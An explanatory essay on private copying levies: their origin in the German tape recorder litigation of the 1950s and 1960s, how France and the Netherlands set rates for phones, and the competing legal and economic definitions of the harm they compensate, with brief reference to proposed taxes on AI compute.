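# Private copying levies on blank media as a precedent for taxing AI hardware

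## What is a private copying levy, and why was hardware charged?

A private copying levy is a charge on devices or media that can hold copies of protected works, such as tape recorders, blank discs and phones. The maker or importer pays it, and the money goes to rightsholders (the authors, performers, producers and publishers who own copyright or a related right in what people copy). The levy normally accompanies a private copying exception, which lets people copy protected works for their own non-commercial use without permission. *Copyright Levies* (Poort, 2013) gives the usual justification. People copy a CD to play in the car, or record a television programme to watch later. Under strict copyright law, this would be infringement, but enforcing the law would cost too much and intrude too far on privacy, so many legislators allow the copying and impose a levy.

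Germany passed the first such law in 1965, after a decade of litigation over the tape recorder.

### The German tape recorder cases

Tape recorders were studio equipment until the early 1950s, when German manufacturers began selling them to households. The machines had separate inputs for a radio and a record player, and Grundig advertised its Reporter model for taping favourite tunes off the air (Bernt Hugenholtz, in Sherman and Wiseman's *Copyright and the Challenge of the New*, 2012).

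GEMA, the German collecting society for music, regarded this as infringement on a large scale. (A collecting society collects money for many rightsholders and shares it among them.) In 1950 its director, Erich Schulze, proposed that every owner of a tape recorder pay GEMA a regular fee for permission to tape at home. Critics asked why a tape recorder needed a licence when a violin did not. They doubted that home taping hurt authors at all, and one pointed out that policing it would mean monitoring people in their homes, which Germans had had enough of. Two manufacturers, AEG and Loewe Opta, agreed to pay GEMA 1% of the production value of each machine. Grundig and others refused, arguing that what customers did with their machines was the customers' business and that the Copyright Act of 1901 expressly allowed copies for personal use.

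GEMA and several record companies sued in late 1952, and the Federal Supreme Court ruled in May 1955. It read the old exception narrowly. The court reasoned that lawmakers had meant it mainly for musicians with little money who copied sheet music by hand, and could not have imagined a machine that let anyone make a near-perfect copy that could compete with a record. It held that authors had a right to payment for every use of their work, whether at home or in public. When the manufacturers objected that nobody could enforce such a right, the court replied, in Hugenholtz's translation, that "the existence of a right cannot depend upon the degree of its enforceability".

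The court found widespread infringement in private homes but ordered Grundig only to warn buyers not to infringe the rights GEMA represented, because Grundig had sold machines suited to unlawful taping and had promoted that use. GEMA had also wanted each buyer to sign a promise to take out a licence, which the court rejected as disproportionate and probably useless. GEMA's licence sales suggest that the court was right to doubt the promise would work. A licence cost 10 and later 12 Deutschmarks a year, and by the mid-1960s about 5,000 private owners had bought one. Manufacturers had by then sold some three million recorders in Germany, so roughly one owner in 600 was paying.

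GEMA next asked the courts to make manufacturers require their wholesalers and retailers to pass on the identity of everyone who bought a recorder, so that it could check up on the buyers or offer them a licence. One commentator likened this to East German rules on buying a television set. The Federal Supreme Court refused the request in its *Personalausweise* ("identity cards") decision of 29 May 1964. The constitution protects the home, and the court thought the intrusion far out of proportion to what GEMA would gain. Even with the buyers' names, GEMA would have needed another way to find out what people taped at home. Buyers could resell a recorder or give it away, and a fair number wanted one for dictation or for recording sounds in nature.

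The court added, though its decision did not require it, that GEMA might ask manufacturers for a one-time lump sum if it could find no practical way to collect from users. The idea was not strange, since record producers and concert organisers already paid royalties and recovered them in their prices.

The government's draft of a new copyright law, then before parliament, instead required the person doing the recording to pay. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Schriftlicher Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (1965), the report of the parliamentary legal affairs committee, prints the draft and the committee's changes side by side. The committee replaced the user's debt with a claim for authors against the maker of any equipment suitable for home recording, in return for the opportunity to copy that the sale created. Importers of foreign equipment were liable too. Only a collecting society could bring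 the claim, and all rightsholders together could take no more than 5% of what the maker earned from the sale. The law passed in September 1965 and took effect on 1 January 1966.

Put in order, the argument for charging the hardware runs like this:

1. Authors deserve payment when people copy their work at home.
2. Hardly anyone who copies at home will buy a licence voluntarily.
3. Nobody can find out who copies what without looking into private homes, and the constitution forbids that.
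4. Every recorder, on the other hand, passes through the hands of a manufacturer or importer. There are few of these, everyone knows who they are, and they profit from the popularity of home taping.
5. So the manufacturer should pay for the opportunity to copy, and can add the cost to the price.

The law now charged for the machine as an easily measured proxy for copying. It therefore also charged people who copied no music, so someone who used a recorder only for dictation paid the same as someone who taped the hit parade every week. This worry had earlier made the government reluctant to introduce a levy, but the committee was not persuaded, because it thought a machine that could tape music would probably do so at least once in its working life. That may well be true, but it is a weak test, because it shows only that most machines did some copying, not how much.

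Hugenholtz credits the levy partly to the market, although the court is usually credited with inventing it. AEG and Loewe Opta had been paying GEMA per machine for years, and in 1958 German publishers and industry had agreed on a lump sum for photocopying in firms. Legislators made such private agreements a general obligation that Grundig could no longer decline.

The manufacturer Uher challenged the new law in the Federal Constitutional Court, complaining that it treated makers unequally depending on whether people used their machines for copying. The court dismissed the case in 1971 because, it reasoned, purchasers ended up paying the levy anyway. The court's *1 BvR 1631/08* (2010), which concerns later copying equipment, cites the 1971 ruling as authority that such charges are constitutional.

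### From tape to phones

Germany had the only statutory levy of this kind for well over a decade. Austria introduced the second in 1980 but, according to a report of the Austrian Parliament, applied it to blank recording media rather than recorders. The German committee had rejected a levy on blank media in 1965 because nobody could tell whether a given tape would be used for dictation or music, although it had just dismissed the same objection to a levy on recorders. Germany changed its position after cheap cassette recorders lowered the price of the machines, and with it any charge tied to that price. A 1983 government bill in the Deutscher Bundestag proposed dividing the levy between the makers and importers of equipment and those of blank cassettes, and both groups paid from 1985.

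Other countries were slower to adopt the levy. In August 1988 a New Zealand newspaper article, *Taxing music tapers*, reported that West Germany and France were still the only members of the European Community charging a levy on tapes. Most of the rest followed within about ten years: the Netherlands in 1990, Spain, Denmark and Italy in 1992, Belgium and Greece in 1994, and Portugal in 1998. Countries then extended the levy to newer media. Hilger (2003), in *Copyright Taxes for Data Carriers*, reports an agreement under which German manufacturers paid €0.174 on each blank DVD from January 2003. A decade later, by Poort's count, 22 of the 27 EU states had a levy. All 22 applied it to blank CDs and DVDs, most to memory cards and MP3 players, and fewer to external hard drives, computers, tablets and smartphones.

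As the levy spread to more kinds of devices, owning one became a less reliable sign of private copying. A 1955 recorder with an input for a record player was fairly good evidence that its owner intended to copy records, but a phone with some memory is very weak evidence that its owner intends to copy anything.

Levies were not inevitable. Britain's government endorsed one in 1986 but dropped it under pressure from tape manufacturers and consumer groups. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled on the video recorder, on facts that Hugenholtz calls quite similar to those of the Grundig case, and reached the opposite result. It held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use, which American law permits without payment, and that the machine's maker was not liable because the machine had substantial lawful uses. The German court had also known about the lawful uses, but treated them only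 as a reason not to ban the machine. The American decision was narrow, and Hugenholtz thinks it entirely possible that one more vote the other way would have led to a full levy there. The levy Congress passed in 1992 covered little beyond digital audio tape, which never became popular with consumers.

### What the 2001 directive requires

European law caught up with national practice in the EU's 2001 copyright directive (2001/29/EC). Article 5(2)(b), which *The Levy Runs Dry* (Poort and Quintais, 2013) quotes and explains, lets member states permit "reproductions on any medium made by a natural person for private use", provided the copying has no direct or indirect commercial purpose and "on condition that the rightholders receive fair compensation". The compensation must take account of whether rightsholders have applied technological measures to the work, such as locks that prevent copying.

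The article does not mention levies, and its exception is optional, so a country may forbid private copying altogether. If it allows private copying, EU law requires it to ensure that rightsholders receive fair compensation, measured by the harm to them. The directive's preamble adds that payment may be unnecessary where the harm is minimal. In principle, the person who makes the copy owes the compensation. The seller of the device may pay instead, for the same reason as in 1964. As Poort and Quintais explain, identifying individual users and collecting small sums from each would be too cumbersome.

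Basing compensation on "harm" departs from the German original, though. The judges of 1955 reasoned that authors have a natural right to a reward for every use of their work, whether or not they lost anything by it. Lawyers call this payment equitable remuneration and measure it by the value of the use. Fair compensation is based on the rightsholder's loss, a test that the EU's Court of Justice made central in its *Padawan* ruling of 2010.

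The reference to technological measures concerns the basic justification for levies. *The Future of Levies in a Digital Environment* (Hugenholtz, Guibault and van Geffen, 2003) observes that levies assume nobody can control private copying or charge each person for it. Digital locks and licences sometimes make both possible, and where they do, the case for a levy weakens.

### A levy or a tax?

The German levy is legally a private debt, though Hilger's title calls the charge on DVDs a copyright tax and people often speak that way. The statute gives authors a claim against manufacturers, and a collecting society enforces it. The money never enters the public budget, whereas a tax goes to the state, which decides how to spend it. Stierle (2024), in *Fair Compensation for Private Copying*, describes levies run by collecting societies as the regular arrangement in the EU. Norway instead pays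 its rightsholders out of the state budget, and Stierle recommends the same for Luxembourg, where the law provides for compensation but the government has never issued the rules for paying it.

In Australia, the levy's survival depended on whether it was a tax. Parliament had put a charge on blank tapes, which a private body was to collect and distribute to copyright owners. Tape manufacturers challenged it, and in March 1993 the High Court of Australia held by four votes to three that the charge was an unconstitutional tax. The majority said private collection made no difference, because a statute compelled the payment for public purposes. The three dissenting judges considered the charge a special kind of debt, because none of the money went into the government's general revenue. One of them, Justice McHugh, added that a public purpose had to be a purpose of government, and that here the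 government merely supervised. The ruling isn't binding outside Australia, but it warns that a court may treat a compulsory charge as a tax even if it is called a levy and the money never reaches the treasury.

Economists also distinguish charges by purpose. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. When a customer buys a recorder from Grundig and tapes a composer's songs, the composer is outside the sale, so any lost royalties are an externality. The textbook remedy is a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax, which is set equal to the external harm so that whoever causes the harm has a reason to cause less of it. The private copying levy was not quite a corrective tax, because the German legislature wanted home taping to continue and authors to receive something for it. The legislature capped the levy at a share of the sale price, which has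 no fixed relation to the harm. A buyer who had paid once could tape a thousand songs for no more than the cost of the tape.

People now discuss the levy alongside proposed charges on AI because the effects that worry the proposers are similarly hard to trace to particular acts, while chips and data centres are easy to count. Some proposers would tax compute, the computing work used to train or run AI, measured in operations, chip-hours or electricity. However, the levy compensates one group for one kind of use, while most compute taxes aim to correct or fund something much broader.

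## How is the rate set, and who pays the bill first?

A company that imports a device into the Netherlands or makes one there pays the levy first. It owes the levy from the moment of import or manufacture, according to *Opgave en Bewijslast 2023*, a guide for payers from the Dutch collecting society Stichting de Thuiskopie. Assembling a PC or refurbishing a phone counts as manufacture.

Suppose a wholesaler imports 1,000 new phones in 2026. It enters the number on the society's website and attaches the purchase invoices, as described in Stichting de Thuiskopie's *Handleiding voor het doen van opgave als NCT* (2025). The society then bills it €5,700 before VAT, at the 2026 rate of €5.70 a phone. The wholesaler pays. The intention is that it then charges shops more, if the market allows, and that the shops charge their customers more. The society's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2020*, describes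 the levy as the consumer's payment, collected from importers and makers for practical reasons.

Companies that trade in volume can sign a contract with the society. They then report what they sold each month instead of what they imported, as Stichting de Thuiskopie's *Importeurs, Fabrikanten & Handelaren* explains. They also pay later and can trade with each other free of the levy, so a phone may be sold several times before anyone owes the levy on it. In return, they accept a yearly audit. Stichting de Thuiskopie's *Toelichting audit* lists the papers an auditor needs, including the name, registration or VAT number, and device count for every levy-free delivery to a professional user, an exporter's customer or another contract holder. A company without a contract always pays the levy on goods it buys within the country, and applies for a refund if it exports them or sells them for professional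 use.

The society counts only phones. Copies matter beforehand, when somebody decides what each phone should pay.

### Percentages, flat sums and gigabytes

A levy set as a percentage of the maker's revenue, as in the German law of 1965, is easy to check against the company's books. But it shrinks when machines get cheaper, as cassette recorders did, even if their owners copy as much as before.

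The Dutch rate is a flat sum per device. The levy on a phone is €5.70, whether it has 64 gigabytes of storage or a terabyte. The declaration is simple because the importer only has to count devices, but the levy is a larger share of the price of a cheap phone. The French deputy Latombe objects to fixed charges for this reason in *Grille tarifaire de la redevance copie privée*, a written question to the government.

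France bases the levy on most devices on their storage capacity. Copie France's *Barèmes de rémunération pour copie privée applicables au 1er janvier 2026*, the French collecting society's price list, still sets rates for blank audio cassettes and floppy disks. The cassette rate is hourly and comes to €0.43 for a 90-minute tape, while the levy on a floppy disk is €0.015. The levy on MP3 players is set per gigabyte up to a ceiling, and the levy on online television recorders is a monthly sum for each subscriber.

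A phone's capacity is a poor guide to how much copying its owner does, because phones also store apps and personal photos. At the €1 per gigabyte that France charges on a mid-sized MP3 player, the levy on a 256 GB phone would be €256. The phone schedule therefore rises in steps, from €0.50 for the smallest memories to €14 for anything above 64 GB. Phones above 64 GB now make up 97% of new sales, according to market shares that rightsholders presented in the Commission copie privée's *Compte rendu de la séance du 15 avril 2026* (2026), the minutes of the French rate-setting commission. Although the rate is nominally based on capacity, nearly every new phone is therefore charged a flat €14.

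### Who decides

In some countries, parliament or the government sets the rates. Belgium's cabinet changes them by royal decree and approved its latest draft in November 2025, according to news.belgium.be's *Aanpassing tarieven vergoeding voor privékopie* (2025). Germany's copyright act used to list the rates. Since January 2008 it has listed only criteria, chiefly how much people actually use a type of device for copying and what the device costs, and collecting societies negotiate the rates with industry associations. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to an arbitration board and then to the courts.

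The Dutch also negotiate rates, through a foundation called SONT, where an independent chair presides over representatives of rightsholders and of the companies that pay the levy. The talks for 2025 failed, so the chair alone decided to raise the phone rate from €5.30 to €5.70, according to SONT. For 2026, a majority of the board kept every rate unchanged because the EU's Court of Justice was still considering whether downloads from paid streaming services count as private copies.

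In France, a commission chaired by a representative of the state sets the rate. Half its members represent rightsholders, a quarter represent makers and importers, and a quarter represent consumers. AFNUM (2023), a trade association of device makers, complained that rightsholders alone control whether proposals pass. The attendance list for 12 February 2026 may help explain the complaint, since 12 of the 22 members present, excluding the chair, represented rightsholders. But not every vote splits along these lines. In 2021 the commission adopted a 40% discount for refurbished phones, and ADAGP's *Private Copying Remuneration Commission votes by a large majority* reports unanimous support for the principle of a separate rate for refurbished devices.

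### From copies to euros

The French commission works to a rule that the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, laid down in June 2011. The levy should bring in roughly what rightsholders would receive if everyone who made a private copy paid for it, supposing that someone could identify and charge them all. (Whether that sum equals the harm to rightsholders is a separate question.) In outline, the calculation is:

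*reference value of a copy = average price of the work × rightsholders' share × 15%*

*rate per gigabyte = value of all copies on an average device ÷ its average capacity*

In the Commission copie privée's *Compte rendu de la séance du 12 février 2026* (2026), rightsholders value a private copy of a song by starting from the average shop price of a track in 2024, which was €1.23 before VAT. They receive 51.2% of this price, or €0.63. The method then takes 15% of their share, on the ground that a private copy is worth less than an original. After an adjustment for inflation, the result is a little under ten cents for a four-minute song, or €1.443 for an hour of music. Rightsholders use the same method to get €1.063 for an hour of film, €0.035 for an image, €0.41 for a book and €0.194 for an hour of audiobook.

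Both sides want to keep the 15%, which industry's representative dates to 1986. The figure is a convention rather than a measurement. Because it multiplies all the other factors in the calculation, a commission that preferred 30% would double every rate.

The next step is to count the copies. The polling firm CSA asked owners of phones, tablets and computers how many files of each kind they had copied in six months, and rightsholders scaled the answers up to two years of use. The rightsholders then removed copies from unlawful sources, which the levy does not cover. This step involves judgement. For images, they lowered the unlawful share from 50% to 35%, citing new agreements with online platforms, which increased the number of chargeable images by 30%. For music from free websites, they lowered it from 10% to zero because nobody in the survey had mentioned an unlawful site, although people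 do not always tell pollsters that they use one.

The example below shows how copies are converted into a levy rate for a new phone. It assumes two years of use, values all video as film and all text as books, and includes copies stored in the cloud. Its quantities were calculated backwards from the sums that rightsholders gave in the Commission copie privée's *Compte rendu de la séance du 13 mars 2026* (2026).

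| Copies in two years | Reference value | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 124 songs of four minutes | €1.443 an hour | €11.93 |
| 3 hours of film | €1.063 an hour | €3.19 |
| 100 images | €0.035 each | €3.50 |
| 8.4 books | €0.41 each | €3.44 |
| 4.2 hours of audiobooks | €0.194 an hour | €0.81 |
| Total | | €22.87 |

The rightsholders' own total was €22.90. The average new phone in the survey had 157.2 GB of storage, so the rate comes to 14.6 cents per gigabyte.

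A rate must still be set for each device. People with twice the storage do not copy twice as much, so multiplying by capacity, which would put about €37 on a 256 GB phone, would set the levy too high. Owners of phones above 128 GB copied 44% more than the average owner, which points to €32.87. In April 2026 rightsholders proposed rates averaging only €20.42 for phones of this size, after checking what share of the shop price the levy would take.

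By November, rightsholders had lowered their requests again. Schmid (2026), in *Et allez, encore une taxe*, reported a request of €20.40 including VAT for a 256 GB phone, or €17 before VAT. The request for a large refurbished phone fell much further, from €14.40 before VAT in April to €2.30, even though the survey had found that people copy about as much on refurbished phones as on new ones. In April, rightsholders had justified a 40% discount from the new-phone rate on the grounds that people keep refurbished phones for less time, so the discount beyond that looks like bargaining.

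Most of the increase rightsholders want over today's €14 depends on counting copies in the cloud. Without these, the survey gives €14.40. Rightsholders said that the cloud adds nearly 40%. For phones, that is roughly the cloud's share of the new total; including it raises the total by 59%. Rightsholders argue that a 2022 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice obliges France to compensate for cloud copies. Industry replies that French law covers only online television recorders, and that automatic backups inflate the count with copies nobody chose to make. The culture ministry has sided with rightsholders. Rees (2026) reported in *Copie privée* that one of the ministry's senior officials went to the commission in September 2026 to argue for charging online storage.

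### Is a copied song more like a record or a stream?

The commission had hoped to adopt new rates for phones and tablets, and its first rates for computers, in 2025. That December, its chair told members that the Conseil d'État had hinted the existing rates were becoming obsolete (Commission copie privée, 2025). Much of the argument since has been about the price in the first line of the formula.

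In 2012 the commission valued music by the price of a download because it expected downloads to take over the market. By 2021 downloads brought in only 2% of French recorded-music revenue, while streaming subscriptions brought in 52%. The rightsholders' proposal for 2026 instead uses an average across all sales, including CDs and vinyl records, but leaves out streaming. Vinyl is expensive and now earns more than half of the revenue from music sales. The chair was surprised to hear that its return had been the main change in the music market between 2011 and 2026. Vinyl, inflation and the change of method together raise the value of an hour of copied music by 87% over 2012.

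Industry's representatives want to average prices over everything people consume, including streams, as a statistics office does when it prices a basket of shopping. A report by the government's culture and finance inspectorates had also recommended counting streaming revenue, and described the old references as nearly obsolete. Counting streams lowers the values sharply because each stream earns so little. In Germany, for example, 236.1 billion streams earned €1.859 billion in 2024, about 0.8 cents each. By the rightsholders' calculation, industry's method divides the value of a copied song by 143, a film by 157, an image by 4.3 and an audiobook by 2.9, and leaves text almost unchanged. For the phone in the table, with the same number of copies, these values reduce the total from €22.87 to about €4.60, three quarters of which is for books.

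Rightsholders think such results refute the method. One of them observed that it would make 534 copied songs worth as much as one copied book, and a single image worth as much as a whole film. Their main objection is the legal one that the Conseil d'État asked what people would pay for an act of copying, and someone who streams a song does not acquire a copy. They compared the method to valuing a house by mixing sale prices with rents. They added that streaming already lowers the levy because subscribers make fewer copies.

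Industry replied that people looking for a home weigh renting against buying, and that music listeners likewise choose between buying, streaming and copying. The 2012 method had itself used cinema tickets to value films, even though a cinema ticket, like a stream, does not give the buyer a copy.

Both sides seem to be pricing the wrong unit. A stream is one listen, while a copy can be played for years, so a value close to the price of one stream is surely too low. But few people would buy a vinyl record to have a song on their phone, so a value that rises with the price of vinyl is probably too high. The number of times people play a copied song would connect the two, but neither formula includes it.

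Pierre-Jean Benghozi, an economist advising the commission, tried a model for music that weighted physical sales, downloads and streams first by listening and then by revenue. Both versions gave values far below those of the rightsholders, according to the Commission copie privée's *Compte rendu de la séance du 26 mars 2026* (2026). A representative of the rightsholders pointed out that his revenue figures covered only producers and left out the share of authors and performers. The omission is real, but that share would have to be very large to account for the difference. Benghozi presented the model as a first attempt and concluded that the commission needed to rethink the approach.

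In July 2025, rightsholders commissioned the polling firm Médiamétrie to ask 1,000 device owners what a copy is worth to them, and used the survey to check that their own values were reasonable. The average answer for copying one song was €1.69, more than the song's retail price of €1.48 including VAT. About 39% of respondents said zero, while 154 people named more than €5 and had their answers capped at €5. Ignoring the survey's weighting, those 154 people account for about 77 cents of the €1.69 average. Industry asked for the median instead. The chair also doubted the figures, given how little one more stream costs, and I wouldn't put much weight on them.

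### The same phone in France and the Netherlands

The two schedules in force show that setting the rates leaves room for judgement. All rates below exclude VAT, and the Dutch rates come from the SONT (2025) decree.

| Device | France, 2026 | Netherlands, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New phone, 256 GB | €14.00 | €5.70 |
| New tablet, 256 GB | €14.00 | €2.80 |
| MP3 player, 32 GB | €32.00 | €1.80 |
| USB stick, 256 GB | €4.00 | €0.90 |
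| Laptop | none | €2.80 |

France and the Netherlands apply the same EU directive, and both owe rightsholders compensation for harm. Heavier copying by the French could hardly explain the whole table, since they would have to copy two and a half times as much as the Dutch on their phones, five times as much on their tablets and nearly eighteen times as much on their MP3 players, but nothing on their laptops. The CSA survey shows that they do copy on laptops, and combined with the rightsholders' values it implies a levy of €29.20 on a new one. French laptops carry no levy because the commission has never set a rate for them. Germany charges €10 per laptop, according to an industry representative at the April meeting, and Belgium and Italy charge nothing.

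Phone levies can differ between countries even if owners' habits do not. One survey of French owners yields a levy of about €4.60 if the commission counts streaming as industry asks, €14.40 if it uses the rightsholders' values without the cloud, and €22.90 if it uses those values and includes the cloud. The Dutch levy of €5.70 lies inside that range. A good deal of money depends on these choices. Rees (2026) reported in *Smartphones, PC… la taxe Copie privée pourrait augmenter de 100 millions d'euros* that industry estimated in April that the proposed rates would bring in nearly €150 million more than in 2024, and that by November the figure was €100 million.

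## What harm does the levy compensate, and can it be measured?

France and the Netherlands are both supposed to base their levies on the harm to rightsholders. That test comes from a Spanish dispute in which the collecting society SGAE claimed a levy on blank discs and MP3 players sold by the company Padawan. A Barcelona court asked the EU's Court of Justice what "fair compensation" meant.

In *Padawan SL v Sociedad General de Autores y Editores de España (SGAE)* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that "fair compensation" has the same meaning in every member state with a private copying exception. Compensation must reflect the harm that authors suffer from "the introduction of the private copying exception". The court accepted that a single copy may do too little harm for anyone to owe money for it, and allowed countries to charge the sellers of devices instead of the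 people who copy. No one has to show that a particular buyer copied anything, because the court presumed that people who buy a device for private purposes use all its functions, including copying. That presumption does not cover devices clearly reserved for business.

The judges did not define harm, however, and at least three definitions are in use.

### Three ways to count the same copies

*Private Copying and Fair Compensation* (Kretschmer, 2011), a study for Britain's Intellectual Property Office, distinguishes between how lawyers and economists define the harm from private copying. Lawyers usually define it as a lost licence fee, the sum the rightsholder could have charged for permission. Economists usually define it as a lost sale, which happens when someone copies a work instead of buying it. A third definition is the value of the copy to the person who made it.

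Suppose ten people own the same CD, and each makes a copy for the car. The copy is worth €1 to the first person, €2 to the second and so on up to €10, and a new disc costs €10. Ignoring the costs of pressing discs and collecting fees, the three definitions give these results:

| Definition of harm | Calculation | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | One person would have bought a second disc at €10 | €10 |
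| Lost licence fees | At the best single price, five people would have paid €6 each | €30 |
| Value to consumers | €1 + €2 + … + €10 | €55 |

The same ten copies cause more than five times as much harm on the last definition as on the first.

A lost sale also does not justify compensation on its own. Kretschmer points out that when a second stall opens in a market and takes customers from the first, we call it competition. The economist John Kay similarly argued that people who lend a lawn mower to their neighbours reduce the manufacturer's sales, but nobody thinks the manufacturer should get a levy on mowers. The rightsholder's claim differs because copyright gives authors control over copying, so the argument soon returns to licences.

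### A licence that nobody could have sold

Kretschmer finds a circularity in the legal concept of harm. If the law permits a copy, the person who makes it needs no licence, so the rightsholder could not have charged a fee and has not lost one. The harm in law from a permitted copy is therefore zero by definition.

One way to estimate the harm is to ask what rightsholders would have earned without the private copying exception. But legislators introduced the exception largely because they could not stop people copying at home. Poort and Quintais knew of no convincing evidence that people copied less in countries without an exception, such as Britain at the time. If people would have copied just as much without the exception, it did little harm, and rightsholders could be owed nothing under a literal reading of *Padawan*.

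The directive's preamble is more helpful to them because it refers to the harm from the act of copying, not from the rule that permits it. The Court of Justice of the European Union also took this approach in *Hewlett Packard v Reprobel* (2015), linking compensation to the harm an author suffers when someone reproduces a work without permission.

Harm from private copying has to be judged against an alternative, either a world where people do not copy or one where they copy and pay. The French rule for setting rates uses the second, which avoids the circularity and makes a calculation possible. But that comparison assumes someone can monitor copying in every home, and the German levy existed because such monitoring was neither possible nor acceptable.

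### Vitorino's test

In 2011 the European Commission asked António Vitorino, a former commissioner, to mediate between rightsholders, device makers and consumer groups. His *Recommendations resulting from the Mediation on Private Copying and Reprography Levies* (Vitorino, 2013) proposed a single definition of harm for the whole EU. It defined harm, relative to a world without the private copying exception, as the value consumers attach to the extra copies they make of works they acquired lawfully. Vitorino called this value "lost profit" and expected it usually to be less than the price of the original but too large to ignore.

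Most of the parties broadly accepted the definition but disagreed about its implications. Some wanted to count every copy in full. Others replied that only the copies people would have paid for should count, and that people will pay less for each additional copy, so a fifth copy of a song may be worth almost nothing. Vitorino leaned towards the second view because he thought counting every copy without considering what people would pay for it could give rightsholders more than EU law requires.

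Poort objects that the value of a copy to consumers differs from the profit a rightsholder loses. In the example above, the copies are worth €55 to the ten owners, but a seller of licences could collect at most €30 at a single price. To collect €55, the seller would have to know what the copy was worth to each owner and charge exactly that, which even very refined pricing does not achieve. The same objection applies to the French survey that asked device owners what a copied song was worth to them. Even if every answer were accurate, the total would be only an upper limit on the lost income.

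The prices in existing licences do not solve the problem either. Poort and Quintais warn that these prices come from people who agreed to pay them, whereas many people who copy would have refused.

### Paying for the copy in the price of the disc

A rightsholder may also have already collected payment for the copy through the price of the original, which economists call *indirect appropriability*. Suppose a disc is worth €10 to a buyer who plays it at home, and a copy for the car is worth another €3. A buyer who knows they can copy the disc will pay up to €13 for it. If the seller charges €13, the price covers both uses, and a €3 levy makes the buyer pay for the car copy twice.

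The levy's effect on music prices depends on when the buyer pays it. A buyer who expects to pay a €3 levy on a blank disc for the car will pay only €10 for the original, so rightsholders receive €13 with or without the levy. But someone who already owns a levied phone has paid the €3 whatever they do next, so the levy no longer reduces what they will pay for music.

Buyers also differ. If half of them have no car, a seller who raises the price to €13 loses those buyers and may prefer to keep it at €10. The drivers then pay nothing extra for their copies. The seller has lost no sales, but could still claim a lost licence fee of €3 per driver.

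The idea goes back to Stan Liebowitz's 1985 study of photocopying. As Poort recounts, researchers who photocopied articles did not buy the journals, but their copying made a subscription more valuable to the library. Publishers could therefore charge libraries more than individual readers, and Liebowitz found that photocopying had not harmed publishers.

Besen and Kirby argued in 1989 that the effect of copying on publishers' profits depends on how good a substitute the copy is and what it costs to make one more. If each further copy takes more effort than the last, because somebody has to organise a growing circle of friends, publishers sell fewer originals at a higher price, and their profits may rise or fall. If each further copy costs the same small amount, copies circulate at that cost, and both the price of originals and publishers' profits fall. Hal Varian's 2005 rule, which Kretschmer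 quotes, is that a seller should allow copying if buyers will pay more for the right to copy than the seller loses in sales.

The music industry's choices fit this account fairly well. Until 2007 every song in Apple's iTunes store had a digital lock, and record companies had put locks on CDs too, but they later moved away from them. Poort cites 2010 research by Sinha and colleagues, which found that removing locks increased both demand for lawful music and what people would pay for it. Some of that increase may reflect annoyance with locks that crashed computers, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that every permitted copy costs the seller money.

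Vitorino applied similar reasoning to licensed services. Someone who pays for a download expects to put it on several devices, so the price already covers those copies and a levy would charge for them again. Later in 2013, the Court of Justice took a different view in *VG Wort v Kyocera*, holding that where an exception covers a copy, the rightsholder's permission has no legal effect and cannot reduce the compensation. Poort and Quintais feared that consumers would now pay twice, but they saw two ways to limit this. A country can lower its levy to take account of digital locks, and the exception may not apply at all where an online service combines a lock with a contract that rules out private copying. The case about streaming downloads that delayed the Dutch rates for 2026 raises much the same issue.

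### Copies that the price cannot cover

Sharing among friends is harder to price than a copy a buyer makes for their own car. Suppose eight people each value an album at €10. Four have nobody to share it with, while the other four are friends who would share one disc and split the cost.

- If nobody can copy, the seller charges €10, sells eight discs and earns €80.
- If the friends can copy and the seller can recognise them, it charges them €40 for one disc and the others €10 each, and still earns €80.
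- If the seller cannot recognise them, it must set one price. At €10 it sells five discs and earns €50. At €40 it sells one disc and earns €40.

The friends' copying therefore costs the seller €30, but only because the seller cannot tell the friends from other customers. Journal publishers avoided this problem because they could easily recognise libraries.

Prices also don't reflect copying that nobody foresaw. People who bought CDs in the 1980s did not expect to make perfect copies at home or carry 500 albums in a pocket, so they paid nothing extra for the possibility. Poort and Quintais describe this as an initial shock that passes once buyers and sellers know about the technology. On that view, a new copying technology could justify a levy, but only for some years.

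The case for harm is strongest for copies from unlawful sources. A person who uploads an album has no dealings with the people who download it, and a shop selling a disc cannot know whether it will supply nobody or millions. The quantities were also large. Kretschmer cites a Canadian survey from 2006–2007 in which the average portable player held 497 tracks, 96% of them copies. Of the 808 million tracks that Canadians copied onto digital recorders that year, 42% came from the internet, mostly without authorisation.

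The Dutch levy used to count copies made from unlawful sources. ACI Adam and other makers and importers of blank discs sued, arguing that they should pay only for copies that the private copying exception allowed. They lost in The Hague in 2008 and again on appeal in 2010, but the Dutch Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which sided with them in *ACI v Thuiskopie* (2014). The court held that the exception does not cover copies from unlawful sources, even if no technology exists to prevent them. It reasoned that a levy that counts these copies indirectly penalises everyone who buys a blank disc, because lawful copiers then help to pay for other people's unlawful copies. The Dutch government said that the ruling applied immediately, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the body that sets the rates kept using the old calculation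 until it could devise a new one.

The ruling is fair to people who copy only what they have bought. It also excluded from the levy the copies most likely to hurt rightsholders. Buyers may already have paid for many of the copies still covered, though copies for family and friends are the main exception. Poort and Quintais had warned the year before that this outcome would weaken the economic case for levies.

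### Is a survey good enough?

Rightsholders reasonably reply that nobody needs an exact figure. GESAC (2010), the European group of authors' societies, welcomed *Padawan* as confirmation that levies strike a fair balance between authors and users. Since the judges presumed that private buyers copy, a country needs only an estimate for the whole population, which a survey can supply. Copies that do negligible harm one at a time can do substantial harm together, as Vitorino also accepted. Rough estimates are normal elsewhere in copyright law. Poort and Quintais note that EU law allows a court to set infringement damages as a lump sum based on the fees that a licence would have cost.

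This is a good argument against setting the levy at zero merely because harm is hard to measure, but a weaker defence of any particular rate. A survey can count copies, within the limits of people's memory and honesty, but it cannot observe what those people would have bought if copying were impossible, although some surveys include the question. Poort complains that these surveys leave out how copying affects demand for the original, which is the effect that indirect appropriability depends on. In 2013 he reported that no one had tested the net effect on profits. Kretschmer adds that some copies are never listened to and others lead to purchases, and that academic studies of these effects had reached opposite conclusions.

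Surveying more people would not help with any of these problems. Surveys are probably good enough to show that people copy more on phones than on USB sticks, and so to divide a levy between the two devices, but they can't determine how large the total should be.

### Reasons that do not depend on harm

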